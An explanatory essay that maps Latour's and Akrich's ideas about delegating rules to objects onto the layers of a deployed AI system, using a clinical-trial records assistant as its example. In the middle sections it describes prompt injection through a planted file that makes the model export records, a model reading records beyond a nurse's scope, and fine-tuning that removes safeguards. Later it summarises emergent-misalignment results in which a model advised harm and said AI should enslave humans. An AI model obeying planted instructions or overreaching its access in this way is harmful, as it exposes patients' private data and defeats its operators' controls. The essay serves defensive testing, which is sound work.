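# Where safety norms reside in a deployed AI system: weights, prompts, classifiers, permissions and human review

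## Background: rules built into things, and the layers of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, settings and people that companies put around it. These systems follow rules. For example, a bank's assistant does not tell one customer another's balance, and a hospital's assistant does not send a patient's record to a stranger. A *norm* is a rule about what the system should or should not do, stated so that an observer can recognise a violation.

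When a deployed AI system follows a norm, an outsider often can't tell which part of the system is responsible. The model may have learned the behaviour in training, or its instructions may require it. A filter may catch the occasional lapse, a permission check may block the forbidden action, or a person may review every output before release. Any of these can produce the same clean record until someone edits the instructions, swaps in a newer model, or turns off a filter that seemed to do nothing.

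In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, colleagues at the École des Mines in Paris, developed a vocabulary for how people hand rules over to objects such as doors, keys and seat belts. Its two most important terms are *delegation*, which means handing the work of upholding a norm to another person or thing, and *inscription*, which means building a norm, and assumptions about users, into a thing's design.

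### A door in Paris

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, starts from a handwritten notice posted one freezing February on the door of a building at La Villette, in Paris, that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The "Groom", a French trademark for an automatic door closer, had broken down, so someone had written a notice asking people to keep the door closed themselves.

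Hinges make a door easy to shut, but people still walk through and leave it open. The norm at La Villette was to keep the door closed in cold weather, and there are several ways to uphold it. A notice takes only a sheet of paper, but it works only on people who read it and care. When Latour crossed the hallway that day, the door was open.

With a porter, only one person needs discipline instead of hundreds, and visitors can be as careless as they like. But his wages use up money for books and coffee, and nobody takes his place if he dozes off or runs an errand. The expense never ends, and two months of good service don't guarantee that he will do his job on the sixty-second day.

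Most of the expense of a mechanical door closer comes at installation, and after that it needs only a little oil. A plain spring slams the door, giving bloody noses to visitors who, unlike regulars, don't know to hurry through. A hydraulic closer is gentler because its piston stores some of the energy of whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly. But it works badly for people the engineers weren't thinking of, such as Latour's grandmother and small nephews, who could not push hard enough to get in, and anyone with their arms full of boxes. It can also fail. At La Villette, the spring beside the piston had given out, though the piston still worked.

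Latour suggests judging what any one of these contributes by imagining it absent and listing what other people or things would then have to do. Without hinges, every visitor would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. The work the hinges do is the difference between that labour and a gentle push. Latour also argues that hinges and people are both actors and that sociology should stop separating them, but the exercise does not depend on this much larger thesis.

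Latour concedes in a note, acknowledging the sociologist Harry Collins, that reasoning about absences has its dangers, and one is easy to illustrate. Suppose the building has both a porter and a working door closer. If you take away just one of them, the door still shuts, so testing each in turn makes it seem that neither does anything.

### From signs to speed bumps

The same norm can take softer or harder forms, from habits in people's heads, through words and signs, to concrete. On a French motorway, Latour slowed down for what looked like a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and saw as he passed that it was a machine. The road engineers could have used the flag alone, a sign, or nothing at all, trusting drivers to notice the roadworks. A harder option was a speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. In an intermediate case, Danish police stood cardboard officers beside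 notorious speeding spots. Speeding fell by a third, according to a 1988 *Guardian* headline that Latour cites. The police planned to swap in real officers from time to time, which presumably would make drivers more likely to slow down for the cardboard ones.

Moving a norm along this range also changes people's reasons for keeping it. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his later book *Pandora's Hope*, Latour describes a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers who obey a sign slow down to avoid endangering students, while drivers who meet the bump slow down to protect their car's suspension. The chancellor sees slow cars either way and is satisfied, but the reasons matter for predicting what drivers will do if the bump is removed, because only the selfish ones will speed up. And once the engineers who installed the bump have left, nobody is there to make an exception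 for an ambulance.

Building a rule or skill into a machine or physical object is not always better than relying on people, and designers do not always do it. Latour observes that most Parisian drivers ignore painted lines and even kerbs, so the city adds heavy blocks to stop them parking on the pavement. Yet the same drivers generally stop at red lights, which cannot physically stop a car, because the thought of a collision or a policeman is enough. He adds that robotics specialists gave up on total automation after learning that many skills are better left with people.

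### Antiprograms: the seat belt and the Berlin key

Latour uses the word *antiprogram* for anything that works against a norm, from carelessness to deliberate attack. In his own example, he was in a bad mood one morning and decided to drive without a seat belt. The car flashed a light and then sounded an alarm, and he gave in after twenty seconds. He then imagines the contest continuing. Engineers connect the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the engine won't start until the driver buckles up, and the driver has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers then design a belt that straps the driver in whenever the door closes, which the driver can avoid only by driving with the door open.

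At nearly every stage, a policeman at the roadside sees a driver wearing a seat belt. He would see the same thing if the driver wore it out of habit. Latour asks whether the morality is in the driver or in the car's wiring, and the policeman can't tell by watching traffic.

Added measures often work on different people. Akrich and Latour's joint glossary in Bijker and Law (1992), *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, gives the example of a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk. Asking persuades some guests, and a written notice persuades a few more. A heavy metal weight on the key ring persuades many of the rest, who want it out of their pockets. The glossary adds that what counts as an antiprogram, a course of action that conflicts with the program, depends on whose program the analyst started from, since a guest who likes to keep the key sees the weight as the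 nuisance.

The cleverest device in the set is a key that Berlin locksmiths made for apartment houses whose tenants kept forgetting to lock the street door behind them. It has a bit at each end. After unlocking the door, the tenant cannot pull the key back out. To recover it, the tenant must push it through the lock, step inside, and turn it again from the other side, which locks the door. Even a tenant who doesn't care about security therefore locks up. The key required new locks, and special holders because it pokes holes in pockets. A malicious tenant can still turn the lock while the door is open, so that the bolt sticks out and stops the door from closing. This is a worse failure than the forgetfulness the locksmiths had planned for, because the door stays open instead of merely unlocked.

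### The user the designer imagined

The locksmiths' forgetful tenant is an example of a more general pattern that Akrich describes in her chapter in Bijker and Law. She argues that designers guess who will use a thing, what those people know and want, and how they will behave, and then build these guesses into it. She calls the result a *script* because it sets out roles that actual users may or may not take on.

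Her main case is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for poor countries, partly to help French solar cell manufacturers find a market. The kit had a panel, a battery and a lamp. The designers worried that people would tinker with it and break it, so they fitted non-standard plugs, wires of fixed length and a sealed battery. They left out a separate switch because it would have given people a way into the circuit. The contractor who installed the kits told owners not to call a local electrician and promised to come by twice a year.

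The kit's wires did not suit the rooms in African homes, and shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach. The design made sense for the designers' customers, the agency and the governments receiving the gift, who needed a kit that would work whatever its owner did to it. It suited a docile user who touched nothing. Akrich had heard the designers describe the kit before she left Paris, but the plugs and the lack of a separate switch did not strike her as important until she saw people trying to turn off the light.

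Real users can also find better uses for a design than its makers planned. In rural Senegal, youth groups lent and rented out small generators that a public administration had given them. The fuel tank made this easy because borrowers could pay for the fuel they used, whereas solar panels would have given the groups no such measure of use.

A safeguard designed around an imagined user works to the extent that real users resemble that person, and the design documents will not show where they differ.

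### What the low bridges do not prove

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the best-known attempt to infer a norm from an object's shape. About two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, outside New York, are remarkably low. Some have only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Following Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built the roads, Winner concluded that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the public beach.

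Scholars repeated the story for years. Akrich (1987) states it as fact in *Como descrever os objetos técnicos?*, the Portuguese translation of an early French version of her chapter. The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) re-examined the evidence in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*. Caro's account of the motive rested on two conversations held decades after the event, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Other roads also led to the beaches. Most importantly, American authorities routinely kept buses and trucks off parkways, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Joerges found a single exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon.

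The dispute over what Moses wanted may never be settled. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges, and he replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). In a mailing-list thread with David Berry (2015), the historian Thomas Haigh was still inclined to think that Caro had been right at first.

Latour's exercise helps with the separate question of what kept the buses off. If every bridge were raised, buses would still stay away because the regulations bar them, and if the regulations were repealed, tall buses would still stay away because they don't fit under the bridges. Joerges's evidence shows that a low bridge may add nothing while a rule already keeps buses out. He goes too far in concluding that the power of built things lies in who has authority over them and hardly ever in their form, since he himself mentions a bus that tried one of the bridges and had its roof torn open. Intention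 is also a poor guide to whom built things exclude. Winner points out that American buildings and buses shut out disabled people for decades, mostly through neglect and without anyone having decided on it.

Similarly, a stern sentence in an AI system's instructions is evidence only that somebody wanted a norm kept. To learn which part of the system enforces the norm, somebody has to disturb the system and watch what happens. According to the glossary in Bijker and Law, a set-up becomes possible to describe only when it is foreign to the observer, when it breaks down, when an analyst reconstructs or imagines its history, or when an experimenter breaches it on purpose. Deliberate breaching is awkward with bridges but often easy with software, because an operator can copy the system, remove one part, and send the copy the same requests.

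### One request through five layers

Consider an assistant for the staff of clinical trials, which test treatments on volunteers. The *developer* is the company that trains the model. The *operator* is the business that builds a product on it, here a firm that runs trials for drug companies. The *user* is the person who uses the product, such as a study coordinator or nurse. The assistant can look up participants' medical records and export them as files. Its norm is that "no participant's record is read or exported unless the requester is authorised".

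A coordinator signs in and types a request to summarise the side effects recorded for participant 0417 and export the record for the trial's safety physician.

Before those words reach the model, the operator's software adds a *system prompt*, which is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model for one product. The operator might use it to explain that the assistant serves trial staff, describe its tools, and instruct the model to open records only for authorised people. The operator normally writes the system prompt and can rewrite it in an afternoon.

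The request also passes through *classifiers and account controls*. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block them. One might score the coordinator's message on the way in and another the answer on the way out. Account controls are limits tied to the signed-in person or firm. They determine who gets an account, how much it may request and when the company suspends it. Developers tend to run classifiers across all their traffic to catch misuse that concerns them in any deployment. The operator will probably have to add a classifier that detects trial participants' records.

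The next layer is the model. Its *model weights* are the numbers learned in training, which determine how it tends to respond. The developer sets them, although some developers let operators train a version further. Given the system prompt and the request, the model might answer, refuse, ask who the coordinator is, or propose an action. It proposes an action by producing text that names a tool and the details to give it, such as "look up record, participant 0417". Other software, not the model, then carries out the action or doesn't.

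*Tool permissions and isolation* belong in that other software. A tool permission is a check outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may run. In this case it could compare the coordinator's sign-in with the trial's list of authorised staff. Isolation limits what the system can physically reach. For example, the machine that writes the export might be connected to the trial's own file store but not to the internet. Operators usually set both, sometimes with tools and sealed-off environments that the developer supplies.

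The last layer is *human review*. A data manager may have to approve each export before it goes out, or someone may read a sample of the logs every Friday, when a bad export could already be up to a week old. The operator normally chooses and pays these people. Developers may also employ reviewers to read conversations that their classifiers have flagged.

These five layers roughly span Latour's range. The system prompt is like a notice on the door, the weights are closer to a visitor's upbringing, the permission check is a lock, and the reviewer is a porter, who must be paid and whose work is uneven. A system prompt works only through weights that the developer trained to follow instructions, just as a notice works only on people who can read. There is also a gap in this norm, because neither the weights nor a fixed system prompt records who is authorised. That information is in a staff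 database, and unless software looks it up, the model has only the coordinator's word.

### What pushes against the norm

Three antiprograms will do for this example, and they differ mainly in who is behind them.

The first is a curious employee, such as a trial coordinator who learns that a neighbour has joined another trial and wants to know what is wrong with him. She has a valid account and no technical skill, and she may give a plausible reason for asking. She only has to type a question and accept some risk to her job.

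An over-eager model can read records it shouldn't without anyone intending harm. A nurse who is allowed to see the records of participants at one hospital asks why people are dropping out of the trial. The model, trained to give thorough answers, retrieves the records of every participant at every hospital. The nurse never asked for them and may not notice, but the system has read hundreds of records she had no right to see.

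The remaining antiprogram is an instruction hidden in a document. Somebody outside the firm gets a file into the trial's folders, perhaps as an attachment to a referral letter, and doesn't need an account to do so. The file contains text telling the model to export records, and the model receives that text when an authorised coordinator asks for a summary of the folder. The norm's "requester" also has to be defined here, because the coordinator is authorised and the outsider is not. The sensible reading is that the requester is whoever wanted the action, so an export caused by the hidden text is a violation even though it happens under the coordinator's name.

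Safeguards can also obstruct people with legitimate needs. A physician who needs a participant's record at three in the morning may be refused because someone forgot to add her name to the access list, much as the heavy door in Latour's example obstructs a grandmother. Turning the physician away does not violate the norm as written, but it is still a bad outcome. If violations were the only measure, a system that refused every request would score perfectly.

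### What it means for a norm to reside in a layer

A norm *resides* in a layer to the extent that violations rise when that layer is removed, averaged over the combinations of other layers present. Write v(S) for the share of attempts that end in a violation when only the layers in the set S are working. The contribution of a layer i is then the average, over the possible sets S of *other* layers, of

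v(S) − v(S with i added).

For any one of the five layers, the other four can each be present or absent, which gives sixteen sets to average over. The simplest average weights them equally.

Averaging handles cases like the porter and the closer, where either one is enough alone. In an invented example with two layers, a permission check stops all of a hundred attempts by curious employees, and a reviewer would also stop all hundred. Removing either layer while the other is in place leaves violations at zero. An operator who tested only this way could conclude that both were unnecessary, remove both, and get a hundred violations. The check prevents no violations when the reviewer is there and a hundred when she isn't, so its average contribution is fifty, and hers is the same.

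The meaning of "removed" depends on the layer. Deleting the weights would leave no assistant, so removing that layer means substituting a comparable model without the training behind the norm. For the system prompt, it means cutting the sentences about records and leaving the rest. Permission checks and reviewers count as removed when they approve everything.

Where a norm resides also depends on which antiprograms it faces. A check against the staff list may stop every curious employee but no hidden instructions, because a hidden instruction arrives under the name of a coordinator who is on the list. A figure for residence therefore applies only to a particular norm, layer and mix of antiprograms. If hidden instructions become more common, the norm will reside elsewhere in the system, even if nobody has modified it.

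## Checking what the model weights enforce

Developers cannot write a norm directly into model weights the way an operator can write one into a system prompt. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and no engineer knows which ones to change by hand to stop it from disclosing medical records. Developers instead write the norm in ordinary language, turn it into examples and grades, and use these in training to adjust the weights until the model's answers fit the norm better. The result is a tendency that can be weaker, narrower or broader than the written norm.

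### From a written norm to a trained tendency

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, publish the documents they start from. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI maintains a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, summarises the new one as a move from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles.

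During training, Claude criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. Anthropic also uses the document to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

One principle might be that people's medical details are private. In a typical version of the method, the developer's software gives a model an invented request, such as a receptionist asking for a colleague's test results, and the model drafts an answer that supplies them. The software then shows the model the principle and tells it to criticise the draft and write a better one. The request and the rewritten answer make one training example, and the software can produce thousands more without anyone writing them by hand. For the gradings, the model writes several answers to one request, and a grader, often another model, ranks them by how well they fit the document.

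The last step changes the weights. Write θ for the weights, x for a request, y for an answer, and p(y | x) for the probability that a model with those weights gives that answer. In simplified form, one update is

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely, η is a small step size, and r is the grade. An answer that the model should imitate gets r = 1. When a grader compares several answers, the better ones get a positive r and the worse ones get a negative r, so the update makes the worse ones less likely. Training repeats this over many examples.

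The norm is not in the formula and affects the weights only through the requests, answers and grades that people choose. If every invented request for medical records was in English and came from someone who was obviously prying, training has done little to directly shape how the model answers a polite request in Portuguese. Grades for other qualities also change the same weights. The model that fetched every hospital's records for one nurse may have learned to be thorough from graders who preferred complete answers. If so, the weights contain both the norm and an antiprogram.

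A model can also learn the document itself. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training. The programmer Simon Willison recounts this in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) and reports that the published version is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Weiss's discovery shows that the text came from the weights, but not how well Claude follows it, since a model that can recite a rule may still break it.

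### Fixed prohibitions and adjustable defaults

Both documents separate a few fixed prohibitions from a larger body of defaults. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every policy and instruction an authority level, and the model is supposed to follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither users nor operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers") can lift the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. But the model will generally roast a user who asks for it, because his request outranks the policy against abuse. Anthropic's constitution likewise has hard constraints, including one against giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and lets operators adjust many other behaviours within limits that Anthropic sets.

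The firmness of a hard rule in one of these documents depends on how reliably training makes the model decline, across all the requests and instructions it may meet. The rule is therefore closer to the red light that Parisian drivers obey than to the heavy blocks that keep them off the pavement, and it is not hard in Latour's sense, as concrete is.

Fixed prohibitions and defaults need different tests. A fixed prohibition should hold whatever the operator writes, so a tester can compare violation rates under a strict system prompt, a permissive one and none at all. If the rate rises without the strict prompt, that prompt was preventing some of the violations. A default is meant to change with the operator's instructions, so a test without a system prompt shows only how the model behaves when the operator has given none.

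The clinical-trial norm doesn't fit neatly into either group. Without the trial's staff list, training can at most make the model generally reluctant to disclose records to people with no apparent right to them. An operator might reasonably relax that reluctance in a product that only physicians use.

### A habit of refusing

Weights can support a norm in at least three ways. The model may refuse any request that resembles those it learned to refuse. It may judge each request by who is asking and why. Or it may lack the knowledge needed to do what the norm forbids. A short test may find no violations in any of these cases, though they fail under different kinds of pressure.

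Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a model's habit of refusing can be shallow in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared chat models with their versions from before safety training and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. Even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once its reply starts with a refusal, because text that opens with an apology rarely continues with instructions. But if a safety-trained model starts to comply, little makes it return to refusing later in the reply. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made its refusals more robust.

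Those models were from 2023 and 2024, and developers have had time to act on the finding. Later work kept the general diagnosis but looked beyond the opening words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety as fragile when it comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It takes up the argument that such training often works as a "wrapper" around the model's abilities, leaving them in place. On this account, a model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information.

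Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them again, using little compute compared with the original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier techniques for making models resist such tampering consistently failed within several hundred training steps, where each step is one update on a small batch of text.

Fine-tuning can also damage a safeguard unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The safeguard rapidly stopped working. An operator who fine-tunes a model on years of trial paperwork only to improve its summaries could weaken a norm in the same way, and should test for this afterwards.

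### A disposition to judge

A developer might want a model to do more than refuse out of habit. A model that refuses everything resembling a records request will turn away a physician who needs a record at three in the morning. A model that weighs the circumstances might give her access, or at least help her find somebody who can. But it might also give access to a coordinator who is curious about her neighbour, if her story is convincing enough, because it can judge only what it sees, and a real emergency and an invented one can look identical from inside the conversation.

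Dispositions also spread in ways that developers don't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

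As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, except that the user asked for it, explaining that it was for a computer security class. That copy didn't turn malicious, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. The likelier explanation is that training on covert harm taught the model something general about what sort of assistant it was. In later work that supports this explanation, OpenAI researchers found patterns of internal activity that resembled a villainous character and tracked the effect. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

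Retraining a model to change one norm can also change others, because all of them depend on the same weights. Testers therefore need to rerun the whole set of tests after any retraining, including the tests for norms that nobody meant to change. Software permissions are usually more separate, so an engineer can rewrite the check on exports without loosening the check on passwords.

Because the effects of narrow training can spread to other behavior, developers have a reason to train on principles. Anthropic warns in its constitution that training a model to follow a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when it won't help the person, could teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to. The emergent misalignment results make this worry plausible, though they come from training on harmful examples, which are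 much more extreme than an overly rigid rule.

A sceptic could reply that a disposition to judge is only a habit triggered by finer distinctions, and some critics go further and argue that training cannot instil norms about actions at all. A tester doesn't need to settle the first dispute. For practical purposes, the tester only needs to know whether the model's answers depend on the facts that matter to the norm or just on the wording of the request, which can be tested by experiment.

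### Missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their first filter flagged documents that contained enough terms from a blocklist and let through the rest, which were more than nine in ten. The strict version removed every flagged document. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than one per cent as much computation as the training.

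The researchers measured what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four options would score 46 per cent, so a model might pass without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

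The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge.

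O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text is scarcer. The dataset they used, with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material was relatively harmless. Results like these also depend on how hard the testers try. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing abilities during pretraining, cites evidence that tamper-resistant models can be substantially less durable under stronger fine-tuning than researchers had previously reported.

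Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few words that convey the unwanted knowledge. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model's command of medical writing with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Matching a model trained on document-filtered text took about one-thirtieth. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and generalised from that training better than unfiltered ones, although developers had worried that a model must understand a danger to refuse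 it.

Filtering facts out of a model's training data protects much less when someone supplies those facts later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, so it complements filtering, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Mixing deliberately wrong biology into the training text gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often increased what they appeared to know.

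Filtering also suits some norms better than others. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

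This makes filtering nearly useless for the clinical-trial norm. Exporting a record takes no rare expertise, and the model receives the record of participant 0417 through a tool, as it received the passages in the experiment. A trial assistant that knew no medicine would leak records as readily as any other, and its summaries would be worse. For dangerous knowledge, however, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could train a model without that knowledge and let it consult a restricted database only when working for trusted users. The norm would then depend on a permission check.

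### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial version of this on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It published the weights for anyone to download in November. Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the text for mid-training, a stage that follows the broad first round of training, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives grades. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

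Kimi K3.1 Pro was tested on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

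With the cuts, the released model fails twice as often, on 19 per cent of tasks instead of 9.5. But the full training would have raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the cuts prevented less than ten of those points, about a sixth. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the released model still performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attack skills.

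The timing of the cuts probably explains some of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its first round of training. The subject also matters, because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to remain good at programming.

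Moonshot's comparison shows how to isolate one contribution well. Moonshot trained the same model with and without the material and gave both versions the same test. But the test measured only ability. A model that could solve 81 per cent of the tasks might attempt all of them or refuse them all, so its willingness would have to be tested separately.

### Door closer or porter

Training a norm into a model's weights has some of the advantages Latour saw in replacing a porter with a mechanical door closer. The developer pays most of the cost once, during training, and every copy of the model then carries the norm without further wages. The weights also stay the same until somebody retrains them, while a porter may get bored and stop paying attention.

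In use, a model responds to the content of each request, rather than treating every request the same way as a fixed mechanism would. It can therefore handle cases nobody listed in advance, but someone can also deceive it or get past it by persisting. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can refuse a request for a record one time and release the record the next, even if the request is identical.

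Unlike porters, who each have their own weaknesses, all copies of a model have the same ones, so a trick that works on one copy can work wherever the model is used. When the developer releases a new version, all the copies change at once, perhaps with no visible difference in how they behave.

If a model lacks the knowledge needed for a harmful task, it does not need to refuse the request unless someone supplies that knowledge.

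### Testing the model by itself

To see what the weights contribute, a tester has to remove the system prompt, classifiers and permission checks, and replace real tools with mock ones. A mock export tool logs the model's request and returns fake data, so no patient's data is exposed and the tester can still see what the model would have done.

How much of the system around the model a tester can remove depends on their access. The developer can remove all of it, and so can anyone who has downloaded published weights. An operator using the developer's service usually can't switch off the developer's classifiers, so an apparent refusal may come from the model or from a classifier. Some services mark replies that a classifier has stopped, and the tester should record those separately.

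The bare test also needs a baseline. Suppose the bare model exports the record in 30 of 100 unauthorised requests, while a comparable model without training on privacy exports it in only 90 because it sometimes misuses the tool. The weights' contribution in this setting is then 60 violations prevented per 100 requests, not 70. With a permission check in place, it might be much smaller.

Next, the tester varies the requests. A model may pass a test with one phrasing only because that phrasing was common in training, so each request should appear in several wordings and in every language the product's users speak. Each version should be run more than once because the model's responses can vary by chance. Some versions should come late in a long conversation, where real users often make their requests.

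Wording can also separate a habit from a judgement. Give the model a short staff list with each request, so that it has what it needs to decide. Then vary two things independently, namely whether the requester is on the list and whether the request sounds alarming. "Could you send over 0417's file?" and "Dump everything you have on 0417" ask for much the same thing. These invented figures show how two models might refuse:

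| Refusals per 100 requests | Model with a refusing habit | Model that judges |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, plain wording | 4 | 3 |
| Authorised, alarming wording | 81 | 6 |
| Unauthorised, plain wording | 12 | 84 |
| Unauthorised, alarming wording | 90 | 91 |

Testing only alarming unauthorised requests would make the models look about equal. Plain unauthorised requests matter more in practice, because a coordinator who is curious about her neighbour has good reason to make her request sound routine.

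People who can retrain the weights can also test how much retraining the norm survives. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological knowledge, and operators most need the version of the test that retrains the model on encyclopedia text. A norm that disappears after a little innocent fine-tuning is still useful as long as nobody retrains the model, but an operator who plans to customise the model shouldn't rely on that norm.

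Finally, a model can avoid a violation without refusing. If it doesn't export a record, it may have declined, asked a question, or mistyped the participant's number. It may also decline after it has already opened the file. The trial's norm covers reading as well as exporting, so opening the file is a violation, and a tester who looks only at the final message will miss it. Testers have to score the log of tool requests and the text of the reply separately.

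Testers can easily mistake a model's inability to do a task for restraint. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions rather than refusing them, but their answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct, and a careless grader might have counted the gibberish as caution. Testers can check for this by running each forbidden task again with an authorised requester. If the model fails then too, its clean record on the unauthorised version is little evidence that the weights enforce the norm, and the next, more capable version may well start exporting files.

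## Checking what the system prompt enforces

An operator who writes a norm into the system prompt relies on the model's weights, which the developer has trained to follow such prompts. A model that has only been pretrained mostly continues whatever text it receives, and might respond to a rule about medical records by writing more such rules. The same rule may therefore protect patients in one product and do very little in another that runs on a different model.

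### What a line in the prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts. Some prompts told the model to refuse anything that might enable harm, others told it to answer directly where possible, and each kind came in vague and more explicit versions. The researchers then counted how often each model refused harmful requests (the hit rate, H) and harmless ones (the false alarm rate, FA). From these they computed two numbers:

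d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A high d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. A low c means that the model refuses readily, whether or not the request is harmful.

The choice of model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of prompt for only 8 per cent. Prompts had more effect on c, where the figure was 29 per cent. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusing prompts than under the answering ones, and average c fell from 0.553 with the answering prompts to 0.302 with the refusing ones. If d′ stays at 2.4, a value within the observed range, that shift raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74 to 82 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4 to 7 per cent. Because of the cost, the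 researchers tried only about 30 requests on each of the three strongest models, so the result comes mainly from smaller models with published weights.

A sterner warning about records in the clinical-trial assistant's prompt would probably make it turn away more coordinators who are just curious, but also more physicians with good reason to ask. These prompts set priorities but gave the models no new facts about who was asking. Including the current staff list might well improve the model's judgement, at least until the list went out of date.

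### The order of authority

Operators and users often want different things, so developers train models to rank instructions by source, a ranking OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order since September 2025 as root, system, developer, user, guideline. Root rules are the parts of the Model Spec that no message can override. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages come from the operator, and guidelines are defaults that anyone can change. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or a referral letter, normally has no authority. Since October 2025, however, the Model Spec has let models defer to some tool outputs when this fits what the user wants.

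Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts precisely. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

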